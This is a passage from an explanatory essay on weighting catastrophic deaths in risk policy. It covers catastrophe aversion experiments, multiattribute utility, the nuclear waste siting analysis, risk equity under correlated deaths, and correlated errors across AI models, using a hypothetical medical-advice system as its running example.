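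Most later experiments agree with Keller and Sarin. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of life-and-death choices, and classify 13 as showing a risk-prone attitude, three as showing catastrophe aversion and three as mixed. In every version of one of the larger tests, by Baruch Fischhoff in 1983, at least 70% of participants chose a gamble over a certain loss of life. The death tolls ranged from 100 to 100,000.

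In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) points out that many government agencies nevertheless give extra weight to large accidents, supposedly because society wants it. He found no earlier evidence that ordinary people did. In his own experiment, people traded off the number of road accidents against the number of deaths in each, and their choices gave an exponent of about 0.84. With that exponent, the medical-advice system would score about 641 and pass easily. But the choices involved between one and six road deaths a year, a range too small to extend the curve to 20,000 deaths with confidence.

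### Why the answers conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how the question is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and officials must choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected deaths. When the researchers described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72% of participants chose it, but only 22% did when they described it as 400 deaths. James Druckman later gave both numbers in the same question, and 43% chose the certain result, about midway between his results for the two separate wordings. A company could therefore make its medical-advice system look better or worse in a survey by changing only the wording.

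The type of hazard also matters. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents in a study of electricity generation, while Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. People feel much more control over a car than over a reactor. If that explains the difference, the exponent partly measures dread of a technology, and an analyst can't apply a value from road safety to software.

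Some experiments measured attitudes to fairness more than attitudes to disaster. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders who were threatened by a disease and had a limited supply of serum. Participants could share the serum equally, which left each islander with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 who lived in the north, which left them with a 5% risk and the other 50, in the south, with a 15% risk. Both plans had 10 expected deaths. All but one of the 53 participants shared the serum equally.

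Rheinberger and Treich count this as a risk-prone choice, because equal sharing spreads the possible death tolls more widely. But the difference is tiny. The standard deviation, which is how far the toll typically falls from its average, is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones. It's unlikely that 52 people noticed this. They also said which plan was fairer, and their answers almost always matched their choices, so they probably chose equal sharing because they didn't want to abandon the southerners.

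People's views about blame also affect their answers. Participants in Rheinberger's study said afterwards that officials should be held responsible for a series of small accidents, but they tended to see a rare large accident as bad luck. But they would be unlikely to forgive a company that had sold the same faulty software to every hospital in the country.

Linnerooth-Buyer offers another explanation, that catastrophe aversion combines two attitudes. Some people dislike large death tolls, while others dislike having a single event decide everyone's fate and would rather each person faced a separate risk. Hammerton and colleagues tested only the first attitude, because their gamble gave each person an independent risk. An experiment about reactors or aircraft involves both. A utility function over the number of deaths can represent only the first, because its value doesn't depend on how the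 deaths came about.

Paul Slovic and others have argued that people become numb to large numbers, so that an accident with 1,000 deaths doesn't feel ten times as bad as one with 100. Raising the number of deaths to an exponent below 1 describes that feeling accurately. But being unable to imagine 900 more deaths is a poor reason to give them less weight. Even if people's answers consistently fit such an exponent, an official should ask, before using it, whether people would defend it after thinking about it.

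No later experiment isolates why Hammerton's participants answered differently from Keller and Sarin's. The studies give little support for exponents of 2 or 3. The fictional country can't use them to determine whether its exponent is above or below 1.07, because a change of wording moves the answers much more than that. The studies also relied on hypothetical choices by people who don't normally run safety agencies, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths. Most of the 22 senior French officials in a 1991 study showed strong catastrophe aversion, although those responsible for local safety may also have been thinking about their own responsibilities.

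### Accidents as signals

Slovic and colleagues' deeper objection applies to every exponent. They argued that the number of deaths is often a poor guide to an accident's effect on society, because people also treat an accident as a signal of what might happen next. For example, a coach that skids on ice may kill 30 people without changing anyone's opinion of coaches, while one unexplained death in a genetics laboratory could lead to laboratories closing around the world.

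They tested this idea by asking people to rate imagined accidents that differed in the number of deaths and in how much the accident revealed about the danger. Ratings of suffering and grief mostly followed the number of deaths. But people's worry, and the effort they wanted to put into preventing another accident, depended more on how much the accident revealed. This supports the earlier distinction between personal and societal impact, but it suggests that the number of deaths is a reasonable measure only of personal impact.

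The best-known case is Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Nobody died, but the accident increased opposition to nuclear power, led to stricter regulation and left the owner with a ruined reactor. Some effects took years to appear. In a later paper, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces its 1986 policy on safety goals for reactors to recommendations from the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

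One problem with scoring a disaster as N^α, where N is the number of deaths, is that Three Mile Island scores zero for every positive α, because its N is 0.

The public reaction to a signal can also be sensible. Suppose the fictional country thinks there is a 90% chance that the medical-advice system's design is sound, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a shared fault, and a 10% chance that the design is bad, with a 5.5% yearly chance. The average yearly chance of a shared fault is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, the figure used so far.

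Then a shared fault occurs in the first year, but an alert nurse notices it and nobody dies. Bad designs produce faults eleven times as often as sound ones, so the chance that this design is bad rises from 10% to 55%. The estimated yearly chance of another fault rises to 0.45 × 0.5% + 0.55 × 5.5%, or about 3.3%. Expected deaths are now 1,250 a year with the system and 1,000 without it. Even though the fault killed no one, the country should stop using the system unless the company can repair the design.

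A risk-neutral official would reach the same conclusion, so a strong reaction to a small accident doesn't have to come from catastrophe aversion. People may just have learned something about the odds. They may also infer too much from the accident. If engineers already knew about the fault and had included it in their 1% estimate, it would be a mistake to treat the accident as a complete surprise.

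### Modelling what happens next

Slovic and colleagues wanted analysts to stop using functions of N, the number of deaths, and instead describe in detail the events that an accident is likely to cause. For each type of accident, an analyst would estimate the immediate deaths, how the public, companies and regulators might respond, and the further deaths and costs those responses would bring.

Suppose the medical-advice system gives three patients the same bizarre and fatal advice. The case dominates the news, and the government suspends the system for two years. The system would have saved 200 lives a year on average, so the accident leads to 403 expected deaths, including the three patients. The power formula would score the three patients' deaths at about 3.7 with an exponent of 1.2, 9 with an exponent of 2 and 27 with an exponent of 3.

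If such an accident has a 5% chance of happening each year, it adds about 20 expected deaths a year. The system still does better than the baseline, with about 820 expected deaths compared with 1,000. But the country now has a reason to plan for small and alarming failures, which the original table of death tolls omitted. Companies can also respond drastically, as Cruise did when it withdrew its driverless taxis across the United States after one crash.

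The suspension might also save lives. If engineers used the two years to cut the chance of the shared fault from 1% to 0.5%, the system would cause 100 fewer expected deaths a year once it returned. After four years of use, that would make up for the 400 lives lost during the suspension. An analysis that leaves out this benefit will count every cautious response as a net loss of lives.

This approach is harder to use than a power of N, which needs only one number for the public's attitude. An analyst who follows Slovic and colleagues has to predict press coverage, elections and lawsuits. Those predictions will often be wrong, and a company that wants approval could assume that the public will stay calm. Still, people can challenge an assumption about a two-year suspension by looking at what happened after similar accidents, but they have no comparable way to check whether α should be 1.05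 or 1.1.

Officials also have to decide how much weight to give a public fear they think is mistaken. Linnerooth-Buyer defends the public, arguing that people care about control, consent and unfamiliar dangers as well as the odds of dying, and that experts make biased judgments too. Governments let consumers choose a car or a toothpaste without testing their reasoning, so she sees no good reason to ignore them only on questions of risk. Her argument is convincing when people's own safety is at stake, but less so when a frightened majority wants to suspend a system that would have saved other people, because those people will die during the suspension whether or not the fear was reasonable.

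## When may the two kinds of harm simply be added?

If the number of deaths measures only personal impact, as Slovic and colleagues' ratings suggest, a country needs a separate score for societal impact and a rule for combining the two. The easiest rule is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The health minister could use this rule because her answers gave two weights that added up to exactly 1. For someone whose weights have a different sum, the rule can lead to the wrong decision about the medical-advice system.

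### Three conditions on preferences

Whether the scores can be added depends on what the chooser prefers. Decision analysts distinguish three conditions.

Preferential independence concerns outcomes that are certain. Personal harm is preferentially independent of societal harm if the chooser ranks levels of personal harm in the same order whatever the level of disruption. Nearly everyone meets this condition, since 100 deaths are worse than 50 whether the country is calm or full of riots. With three or more measures, analysts apply the same test to pairs of measures. If money also counts, for instance, the number of deaths a minister would accept to avoid a given disruption should not change with the price of the system.

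Utility independence extends the idea to gambles. The health minister met this condition in her interview, because her preferences among gambles on deaths did not depend on the level of disruption. Another minister might be risk neutral over deaths in calm times but, in a national crisis, accept 15,000 certain deaths to avoid an even chance of 0 or 25,000. He always prefers fewer deaths, so he meets the condition of preferential independence, but no single curve describes his attitude to gambles on deaths. The analyst also has to test whether preferences among gambles on disruption depend on the number of deaths, because utility independence can hold in one direction and fail in the other.

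Additive independence is an even stricter condition. It holds if the chooser cares only about the separate odds of each kind of harm, not about whether the two occur together.

*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) shows by example that utility independence does not imply additive independence. A person scores being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy and poor at 2, ill and wealthy at 1, and ill and poor at 0. This person prefers a higher chance of health whether rich or poor, and a higher chance of wealth whether healthy or ill, so each is utility independent of the other. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average score is 2. If health and wealth always occur together, the chance of each is still 50%, but the average is 2.5. The average rises because wealth adds 3 points in good health and only 1 point in bad health.

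All three conditions concern the chooser's preferences, and none requires deaths and disruption to be independent in probability. Two events are independent in probability if learning that one has happened doesn't change the odds of the other. Deaths and disruption clearly aren't, because a fault that kills 20,000 people will also cause an uproar. But a chooser can expect the two to come together and still mind each exactly as much with the other as without it, so the fact that deaths cause disruption is no objection to adding the scores.

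Independence in probability can still make a comparison easier. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, assume that each measure is utility independent of the rest. They prove that an option that does better than another on every measure must then be better overall if the scores can be added, or if the measures are independent in probability under both options.

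Otherwise an option that is better on each scale can be worse overall, and their counterexample carries over to personal and societal harm. Suppose the overall score is P × S, so that the worst level of either harm gives the lowest possible score, 0. Option A has an even chance of the worst personal harm with no disruption or the worst disruption with no personal harm. Option B has a 1/4 chance of each of those outcomes and a 1/2 chance that P and S are both 1/3. Option A is better on each scale, with an average of 1/2 against 5/12. But A always scores 0 overall, while B averages 1/18. A government that asked one office to report on deaths and another to report on disruption would choose A, because both offices would recommend it.

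### The interaction term

The equation is easier to read with scores for harm, so let dP = 1 − P and dS = 1 − S. Each runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst harm under consideration. If each kind of harm is utility independent of the other, the overall harm D is:

D = kP × dP + kS × dS + K × kP × kS × dP × dS

This is the earlier equation for U in a different form, with D = 1 − U. The weight kP is the score for the worst personal harm with no disruption, and kS is the score for the worst disruption with no personal harm. K shows whether the two harms are worse together than the sum of each alone. Since D has to equal 1 when both are at their worst:

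kP + kS + K × kP × kS = 1

The analyst only has to ask for kP and kS, because they determine K. If a chooser scores each harm alone at 0.4, the two scores add up to 0.8, so the third term must equal the remaining 0.2. K is therefore 0.2 ÷ (0.4 × 0.4) = 1.25.

When kP and kS add up to 1, K is 0 and the equation is a weighted sum, called the additive form. When they don't, analysts call it the multiplicative form, because it can be rearranged into a product:

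1 + K × D = (1 + K × kP × dP) × (1 + K × kS × dS)

Keeney (1975) points out in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that both forms need the decision maker to supply one curve and one weight for each measure. The additive form therefore saves no interview questions, but it makes forecasting easier because the analyst can estimate the odds of each death toll and the odds of each level of disruption separately. With the multiplicative form, the analyst also needs the odds of each combination.

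### Testing whether K is zero

The test for additive independence compares two gambles. The all-or-nothing gamble has an even chance of both harms at their worst or neither. The one-or-the-other gamble has an even chance of the worst personal harm in a calm country or the worst disruption with no deaths. Both gambles give each harm a 50% chance. For the chooser with kP = kS = 0.4 and K = 1.25, they score:

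All or nothing: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

One or the other: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4

Lower scores are better because they measure harm. This chooser prefers one calamity for certain to an even chance of both or neither. A weighted sum would give the two gambles the same score whatever the weights, so anyone who cares about the difference between them cannot simply add the two kinds of harm.

The gap between the two scores is half of K × kP × kS, so someone who gives both harms some weight and is indifferent between the gambles must have K = 0. Conversely, when K is 0, the average of D is kP times the average of dP plus kS times the average of dS, so only the separate odds of the two harms matter.

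K can also be negative. If the health minister had answered 60% and 30% in her interview, kP would have been 0.7 and kS 0.4, which add up to 1.1, so K would be about −0.36. She would then prefer the all-or-nothing gamble, which scores 0.5, to the one-or-the-other gamble, which scores 0.55. She might feel that a national uproar adds little to the loss of 25,000 people, or that so many deaths ought to cause an uproar.

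People without technical training can answer questions about two harms. Keeney interviewed a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance the risk of running short against the waste of discarding blood after its legal limit of 21 days. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, but Keeney found that her preferences met the conditions for utility independence, and he thought the interview went very smoothly. But she dealt with shortages and wasted blood every week, so the choices she was asked about were far easier to imagine than the health minister's.

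Asking about milder harms would help the minister, but an analyst can then miss the interaction. If each harm is at a tenth of its worst level, the same chooser scores the all-or-nothing gamble at 0.041 and the one-or-the-other gamble at 0.040. Few people would notice the difference, so an analyst who asks only about mild harms will tend to conclude that the scores can be added.

### Why separate harms that both follow from deaths?

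Deaths cause both the grief and the disruption, so the test might seem pointless. If disruption always rose in step with the death toll, nobody would face anything like the one-or-the-other gamble, and a single curve over the number of deaths would be enough.

But one kind of harm is often large when the other is small. The fictional country's misdiagnosis deaths get little news coverage, while Three Mile Island caused years of disruption without killing anyone. The medical-advice system could replace some little-noticed deaths with a smaller number of notorious ones, which would reduce personal harm and increase societal harm. A minister who has only thought about total deaths cannot evaluate that change.

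### When the scores should not be added

Suppose the shared fault causes a panic, crowds fill the hospitals, and some patients die because ambulances can't reach them. A minister who imagines this will say that deaths and disruption are worse together than the sum of each alone, which makes K positive, because she is predicting more deaths. The analyst should add those deaths to the forecast as personal harm and ask her again with a death toll that includes them. If the minister is then indifferent between the gambles, the scores can be added. Keeping the old K after adding these deaths would count them twice.

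Changing the definition of personal harm can repair other failures too. Bereaved families may suffer more if the courts and pension offices have stopped working. If they do, the number of deaths no longer measures personal harm. The analyst could measure the families' suffering instead and predict more of it when disruption is severe. The two scores could then be added, but the personal score would depend on somebody's judgment of suffering, which is harder to check than a death toll.

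Some interactions reflect real preferences, and no new definition should remove them. A minister might think that a country can recover from 25,000 deaths or from the collapse of its government, but not from both in the same year. If an analyst added a third measure called "ability to recover" whose value was only the product of the other two harms, it would be the same interaction under a different name, and keeping K would be more honest.

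If utility independence fails, neither form is strictly correct. Keeney says either one may still be a good approximation, and the analyst can also use different equations over different ranges. The fictional country could use one equation for years with a few hundred deaths and another for catastrophes. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on how closely matched the options are.

### Adding the scores for the medical-advice system

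Take expected deaths as the measure of personal harm. For societal harm, use the power formula with an exponent of 1.2, which gives 1,000 for the baseline and about 2,050 for the system. If w is the weight on the societal score, the totals are:

Without the system: 1,000 + w × 1,000

With the system: 800 + w × 2,050

The system has the lower total only if w is below about 0.19 (200 ÷ 1,050). At that weight, the societal harm of one ordinary death is as bad as the personal harm of about a fifth of a death, and the societal harm of a fault that kills 20,000 people is as bad as the personal harm of about 27,600 deaths. An official who thinks the aftermath of such a fault would be worse than that should reject the system. The country had to reject the system when the exponent of 1.2 applied to the whole score. Here the exponent applies only to societal harm, so the country can accept the same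 exponent and still adopt the system if w is low enough.

This calculation assumes that K is 0. Comparing two officials who use the same curves shows how much that assumption matters. For both, the worst case on each scale is 25,000 deaths in one accident, and the worst personal harm alone is as bad as the worst societal harm alone. The first official is indifferent between the two gambles, so his weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The second has the weights of 0.4 and the K of 1.25 from the test.

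| | Harm without the system | Harm with the system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores added (kP = kS = 0.5, K = 0) | 0.0226 | 0.0214 | adopt |
| Harms worse together (kP = kS = 0.4, K = 1.25) | 0.0182 | 0.0184 | do not adopt |

The officials disagree only about whether the harms are worse together, and that is enough to change the decision. In a year with the shared fault, dP is 0.82 and dS is 0.77, so both harms are close to their worst. Such a year has only a 1% chance of occurring, but it accounts for nearly all of the interaction. With equal weights on the two harms, the choice changes when K reaches about 0.95. The analyst therefore has to ask about the two gambles before adding the harms.

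### Choosing a site for nuclear waste

American officials used an additive model for a decision in the 1980s. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites for an underground store for highly radioactive waste, and to recommend three of them to the President for detailed study. In *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) evaluated the five nominated sites and estimated that the detailed study, including digging exploratory shafts, could cost up to $1 billion a site.

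A report by the Department of Energy (1986) sets out the full analysis. It used 14 measures for the period before the store was sealed. Eight counted deaths from radiation and accidents among workers and the public, at the site and during transport. Four rated damage to scenery, historic places, wildlife and local communities, and two covered costs. Two further measures covered radiation released after sealing.

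Keeney interviewed four senior managers from the office responsible for recommending sites. They judged 10 accidental deaths of transport workers to be as bad as 2.5 deaths among the public, whatever the levels of the other measures, which supported preferential independence. They were indifferent between 10 certain deaths among the public and an even chance of 0 or 20, which showed that they were risk neutral. Their answer was the same whether the store cost $6 billion or $18 billion, which supported utility independence.

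To test additive independence, Keeney asked them to compare two gambles. The first gave an even chance of either 20 public and 10 worker deaths or no deaths at all. The second gave an even chance of either 20 public deaths or 10 worker deaths. They were indifferent between the two, as they were in similar tests with public deaths and the cost of the store, and with cancer deaths before and after the store was sealed.

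These three tests covered only a few of the possible pairs, but in theory one test can be enough. If the measures meet the other independence conditions, every interaction depends on the same constant, K, so finding one pair that doesn't interact shows that K is zero and that no other pair does either. Ha and Haddawy note that if each measure is only utility independent of the rest, the number of constants grows exponentially with the number of measures. Fourteen measures could require 16,383 constants.

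But the shortcut depends heavily on a few answers. None of the three tests paired deaths with harm to local communities, and that measure covered housing, jobs and land use near the site, not national alarm after a fatal accident. The transport gambles also stopped at 20 public deaths and 10 worker deaths, the full range the analysts considered for those measures. Indifference at that scale is weak evidence about an accident that kills 20,000 people.

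The managers treated one public death as equivalent to $4 million in extra cost and one worker death as equivalent to $1 million. Going from no harm to the worst harm to local communities was equivalent to $500 million, or 125 public deaths. With these trade-offs, the analysts could convert every measure to dollars and add the results.

| Site | Estimated deaths before sealing | Those deaths, $ million | All harms and costs before sealing, $ million |
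|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 40 | 83 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 39 | 64 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 43 | 74 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 44 | 80 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | 72 | 120 | 14,492 |

The overall order stayed the same when the Department of Energy changed the value judgments. It multiplied the values of both kinds of death by 5 and by 25, so that a public death was equivalent to $100 million at the highest setting. It also tried valuing worker and public deaths equally, and at a ratio of 20 to 1. To test attitudes to risk, it replaced the straight line for deaths with two curves. An even chance of 0 or 350 worker deaths was as bad as 250 certain deaths on one curve, and as bad as 100 on the other.

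The analysts also tested the additive form by transforming the total score with an exponential curve, which turns the sum into a product and so gives the multiplicative form. They assumed a 20% chance that every measure at a site would be at the bad end of its range, a 20% chance that all would be at the good end, and a 60% chance of the central estimates. A chooser who especially dislikes several things going wrong at once would give extra weight to the bad case, but the order of the sites did not change.

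Most of the stability in these results comes from the full cost of the store, from siting to final closure, which ranged from $7.5 billion at Yucca Mountain to $12.9 billion at Hanford. Deaths made up less than 1% of the total at every site. Richton Dome's lower score for deaths would have moved it ahead of Yucca Mountain only if the managers had valued a public death at more than $240 million, with the same ratio between the values of public and worker deaths. Because cost dominated the other measures, the form of the equation could hardly matter. The medical-advice system has no such dominant measure, so the sensitivity tests on nuclear waste give no reason to assume that its two harms can be added.

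The final choice departed from the order in the table. On May 28, 1986, the Secretary announced that the President had approved sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington, according to *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), a report in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange. The Washington site, Hanford, had come last. The Department of Energy had warned in its analysis that the three best sites might not make the best set of three, because a set could also offer a variety of rock types. The top three were Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith County, in that order, but the second and third were both in salt, and a problem with salt might have ruled out both. The value of a set of sites, like the combined harm from deaths and disruption, can differ from the sum of its parts.

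## What changes when one fault can kill many people at once?

The medical-advice system's shared fault has a 1% chance of killing 20,000 people, so it accounts for 200 expected deaths a year. These deaths are dependent, meaning that their probabilities are linked. If one patient dies of the fault, thousands of others probably do too.

A shared fault can make the yearly death toll far more variable even when the link between any two patients' deaths is tiny. Suppose again that the system serves 10 million people. In a year with the fault, each of them has a 1-in-500 chance of dying from it, and in other years none of them does. The correlation between two patients' deaths is then only about 0.002, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that the two always live or die together. That is too small to notice by studying pairs of patients, but its effect adds up across all the pairs among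 10 million people. The yearly toll averages 200 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 1,990 instead of the roughly 14 it would have if the deaths were independent.

### Two people with separate risks

Keeney's theorem about fairness shows that, if deaths are independent, anyone who wants to spread risks evenly must be risk prone about the number of deaths. An example with two people is enough to show why.

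Let them die with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and keep the sum of the two fixed, so that expected deaths are the same however an official divides the risk. Because the deaths are independent, the chance of each toll is:

Both die: p₁p₂

Exactly one dies: p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

Nobody dies: 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂

Multiplying each chance by the utility of that number of deaths and collecting terms gives:

EU = (1 − p₁ − p₂) × u(0) + (p₁ + p₂) × u(1) + p₁p₂ × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

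With the sum fixed, only the last term depends on how the official divides the risk, and p₁p₂ is largest when the two risks are equal. If he prefers equal risks, the number in brackets must therefore be positive, so u(0) + u(2) is more than 2u(1) and he is risk prone. *Equity and Public Risk* also shows that a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

If one person faces a 20% risk of death and another faces none, there is a 20% chance of one death and no chance of two. If each instead faces an independent 10% risk, the chance of exactly one death falls to 18%, the chance of no deaths rises from 80% to 81%, and the chance of two deaths rises from 0 to 1%. Equalizing the risks therefore makes the best and worst outcomes more likely by one percentage point each. A catastrophe-averse official gives more weight to the added chance of two deaths than to the added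 chance of none, so he has to leave the whole risk with one person, an implication that few people who call themselves catastrophe averse have accepted.

### When the deaths are linked

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, drop the assumption of independence. They let the chance that both people die, π, take any value that the two separate risks allow. The equation stays the same except that π replaces p₁p₂. If ρ is the correlation between the two deaths, then:

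π = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each person's own risk of death stays fixed, a higher correlation therefore means a higher chance that both die. Bernard and colleagues call one set of odds more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected deaths and every risk-averse chooser prefers the second. With two people, this is true exactly when the first set has the higher π.

An official can now equalize two people's risks without adding any chance that both die. If each faces a 10% risk but they can never die together, there is a 20% chance of one death and an 80% chance of none, the same odds as when one person bore the whole 20%.

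In an example from Bernard and colleagues, one person starts with a 1/2 chance of dying and another with a 1/4 chance, and the two risks are independent. A policy then changes each person's chance to 3/8, which keeps expected deaths at 0.75.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks, independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Equal risks, never die together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 | −0.6 |
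| Equal risks, die together slightly less often than by chance | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | −0.07 |
| Equal risks, always die together | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 1 |

In this example, equalizing the two risks makes the odds more catastrophic than at the starting point if the new correlation is above −0.07, and less catastrophic if it is below. The threshold varies from case to case, but evening out two risks provably makes the odds more catastrophic whenever the correlation stays the same or rises. An official can therefore avoid Keeney's conflict only if the fairer policy also lowers the correlation between the deaths by enough.

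New technology can strengthen that link instead. Bernard and colleagues imagine a better navigation system for cars that evens out accident risk by making up for differences in driving skill. But a software bug could crash the system in every car on the same day. The medical-advice system would likewise give a farmer the same advice as a patient who lives next to a teaching hospital, and expose both to the same fault.

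With more than two people, correlations between pairs no longer determine how likely each number of deaths is. In another of their examples, three people each have a 50% chance of dying, and every pair is uncorrelated. Exactly two of them die with probability 3/4, and nobody dies with probability 1/4. Exactly one death or three deaths never happen, though independent risks would produce one of those outcomes half the time. An analyst who tested only pairs would wrongly conclude that the three risks were independent, and someone who tests AI models two at a time can make the same mistake.

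### Four ways to lose one life in a thousand

Linnerooth-Buyer compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people. Under each risk, every person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is one.

| Risk | What happens | Chance of no deaths | Chance of 10 or more deaths | Average of N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | each person faces a separate 1-in-1,000 risk | 37% | 1 in 9 million | 2 |
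| B | a 1-in-10 chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 risk | 90% | 5.4% | 11 |
| C | a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The last column is the score under Wilson's exponent of 2, by which C is about 500 times as bad as A.

Risk B is easy to overlook because its victims can die one by one, in different places. Linnerooth-Buyer borrows an example from Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, in which two chemicals treat a disease equally well. One gives each patient a 1-in-1,000 risk of cancer. The other has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of giving each patient a 1-in-100 risk. The cancers caused by the second chemical are dependent because all patients share the same uncertainty about whether it is dangerous.

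The shared fault has the same structure as B, with a 1% chance that everyone faces a 1-in-500 risk. The 100 deaths from separate errors may also be partly dependent on each other, because if the company has underestimated how often the system gives bad advice, the estimate is too low for all 10 million users at once.

Linnerooth-Buyer then adds a risk D, in which two of the 1,000 people each face a 50% chance of death and the other 998 face none. Expected deaths are still 1, but the average of N² is only 1.5, so an official with an exponent of 2 has to prefer D to A. Many people would surely rank D last, because it concentrates the whole risk on two people, and still prefer A to B and C.

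Keeney's argument, as she presents it, implies that nobody who maximises expected utility can rank A above D and also above B or C. This is slightly too strong, because a utility curve that is risk prone up to about five deaths and steeply risk averse beyond that would produce this ranking. But someone with that curve would stop favouring equal risks once the possible death tolls were large, which is presumably when fairness matters to the most people.

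### Fairness before and after the event

A more natural solution is to represent fairness separately from the curve over the number of deaths. Researchers distinguish fairness before the event (*ex ante* equity), which concerns each person's chance of dying, from fairness after it (*ex post* equity), which concerns how the deaths are distributed.

*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) illustrates the difference with a sinking boat that has four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that exactly two passengers die, or let all four board, with a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks and kills everyone. Each passenger has a 50% chance of dying under either plan, so the plans are equally fair before the event. Only letting everyone board ensures that all four share the same fate, and whether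 that makes it the better plan is disputed. A catastrophe-averse skipper would draw lots, and one who valued a common fate would let everyone board. Peter Fishburn wrote axioms for both attitudes, and for indifference between the two plans.

Keeney and Robert Winkler, and separately Rakesh Sarin, proposed scoring each of these concerns on its own. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity considerations in public risks evaluation*, describe this approach as mainly considering the number of deaths, fairness before the event and fairness after it. An official can then be risk averse about deaths and also want equal risks without contradicting himself, but he has to decide how much extra chance of disaster he would accept to make the risks more equal. Bernard and colleagues also conclude that officials who care about both may have to use a method with several criteria, because the usual formulas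 for social welfare cannot represent the trade-off.

Valuing fairness in how risk is spread before the event can conflict with expected utility theory. In another example from Gajdos and colleagues, a hurricane may destroy one of two cities with 50 residents each, and both are equally likely targets. The government can protect one city completely or halve the risk to both. The chance that 50 people die is the same under every plan. If we consider only who might die, halving both risks is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to decide which city to protect. The expected utility of that coin toss is the average of the expected utilities of the two one-city plans, so if those plans are equally good, halving both risks cannot be better than either.

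Gajdos and colleagues still prefer sharing because they consider it fairer, and most people would agree. The residents of an unprotected city can complain that the government gave them no help, even if the hurricane misses them. An official who takes that complaint seriously has to value the chances people had as well as what happened to them.

Beyond these two kinds of fairness, society may also care whether the victims all come from one family or neighbourhood. Suppose the fictional country gave each of its regions a different medical-advice system. Any deaths from a fault in one system would then be confined to a single region, while those from a fault in a national system would be spread across the country.

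### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using several AI models from different companies reduces the danger of a shared fault only if the models fail on different occasions.

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write versions of the same program independently, and the versions still tended to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tests the same idea with AI agents as the programmers. The agents' programs also had correlated faults, although a majority vote among several programs was more reliable, on average, than a single program.

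*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of language models, supports the same conclusion. It examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The country therefore could not expect to solve the problem by waiting for better models. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make two models look wrong when both are right.

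Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. The medical equivalent would be a patient who asks several systems for a second opinion and gets the same bad advice from each.

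Forecasting gives a higher number, but it is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, to give probabilities for 568 questions with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. However, Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief, so some of the 0.77 comes from this definition of error.

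Correlations like these limit what extra models can add. If n models have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging their answers reduces the variance of the error as much as this number of independent models would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states the same limit as a minimum error that remains however many models are added.

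*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when different small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, their errors had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from a single model were typically worth 1.1 to 1.3. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models from eight families answered questions about pictures and were worth 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

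The medical evidence is more mixed. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) started from 7,010 mistakes by AI systems and reproduced 3,390 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The share reproduced was 2.9% for lifestyle advice but 74.1% for patient safety and triage, where a mistake is most likely to kill. Medical experts validated 215 of the reproduced mistakes, and when the researchers tested 12 models on these, few were made by all 12.

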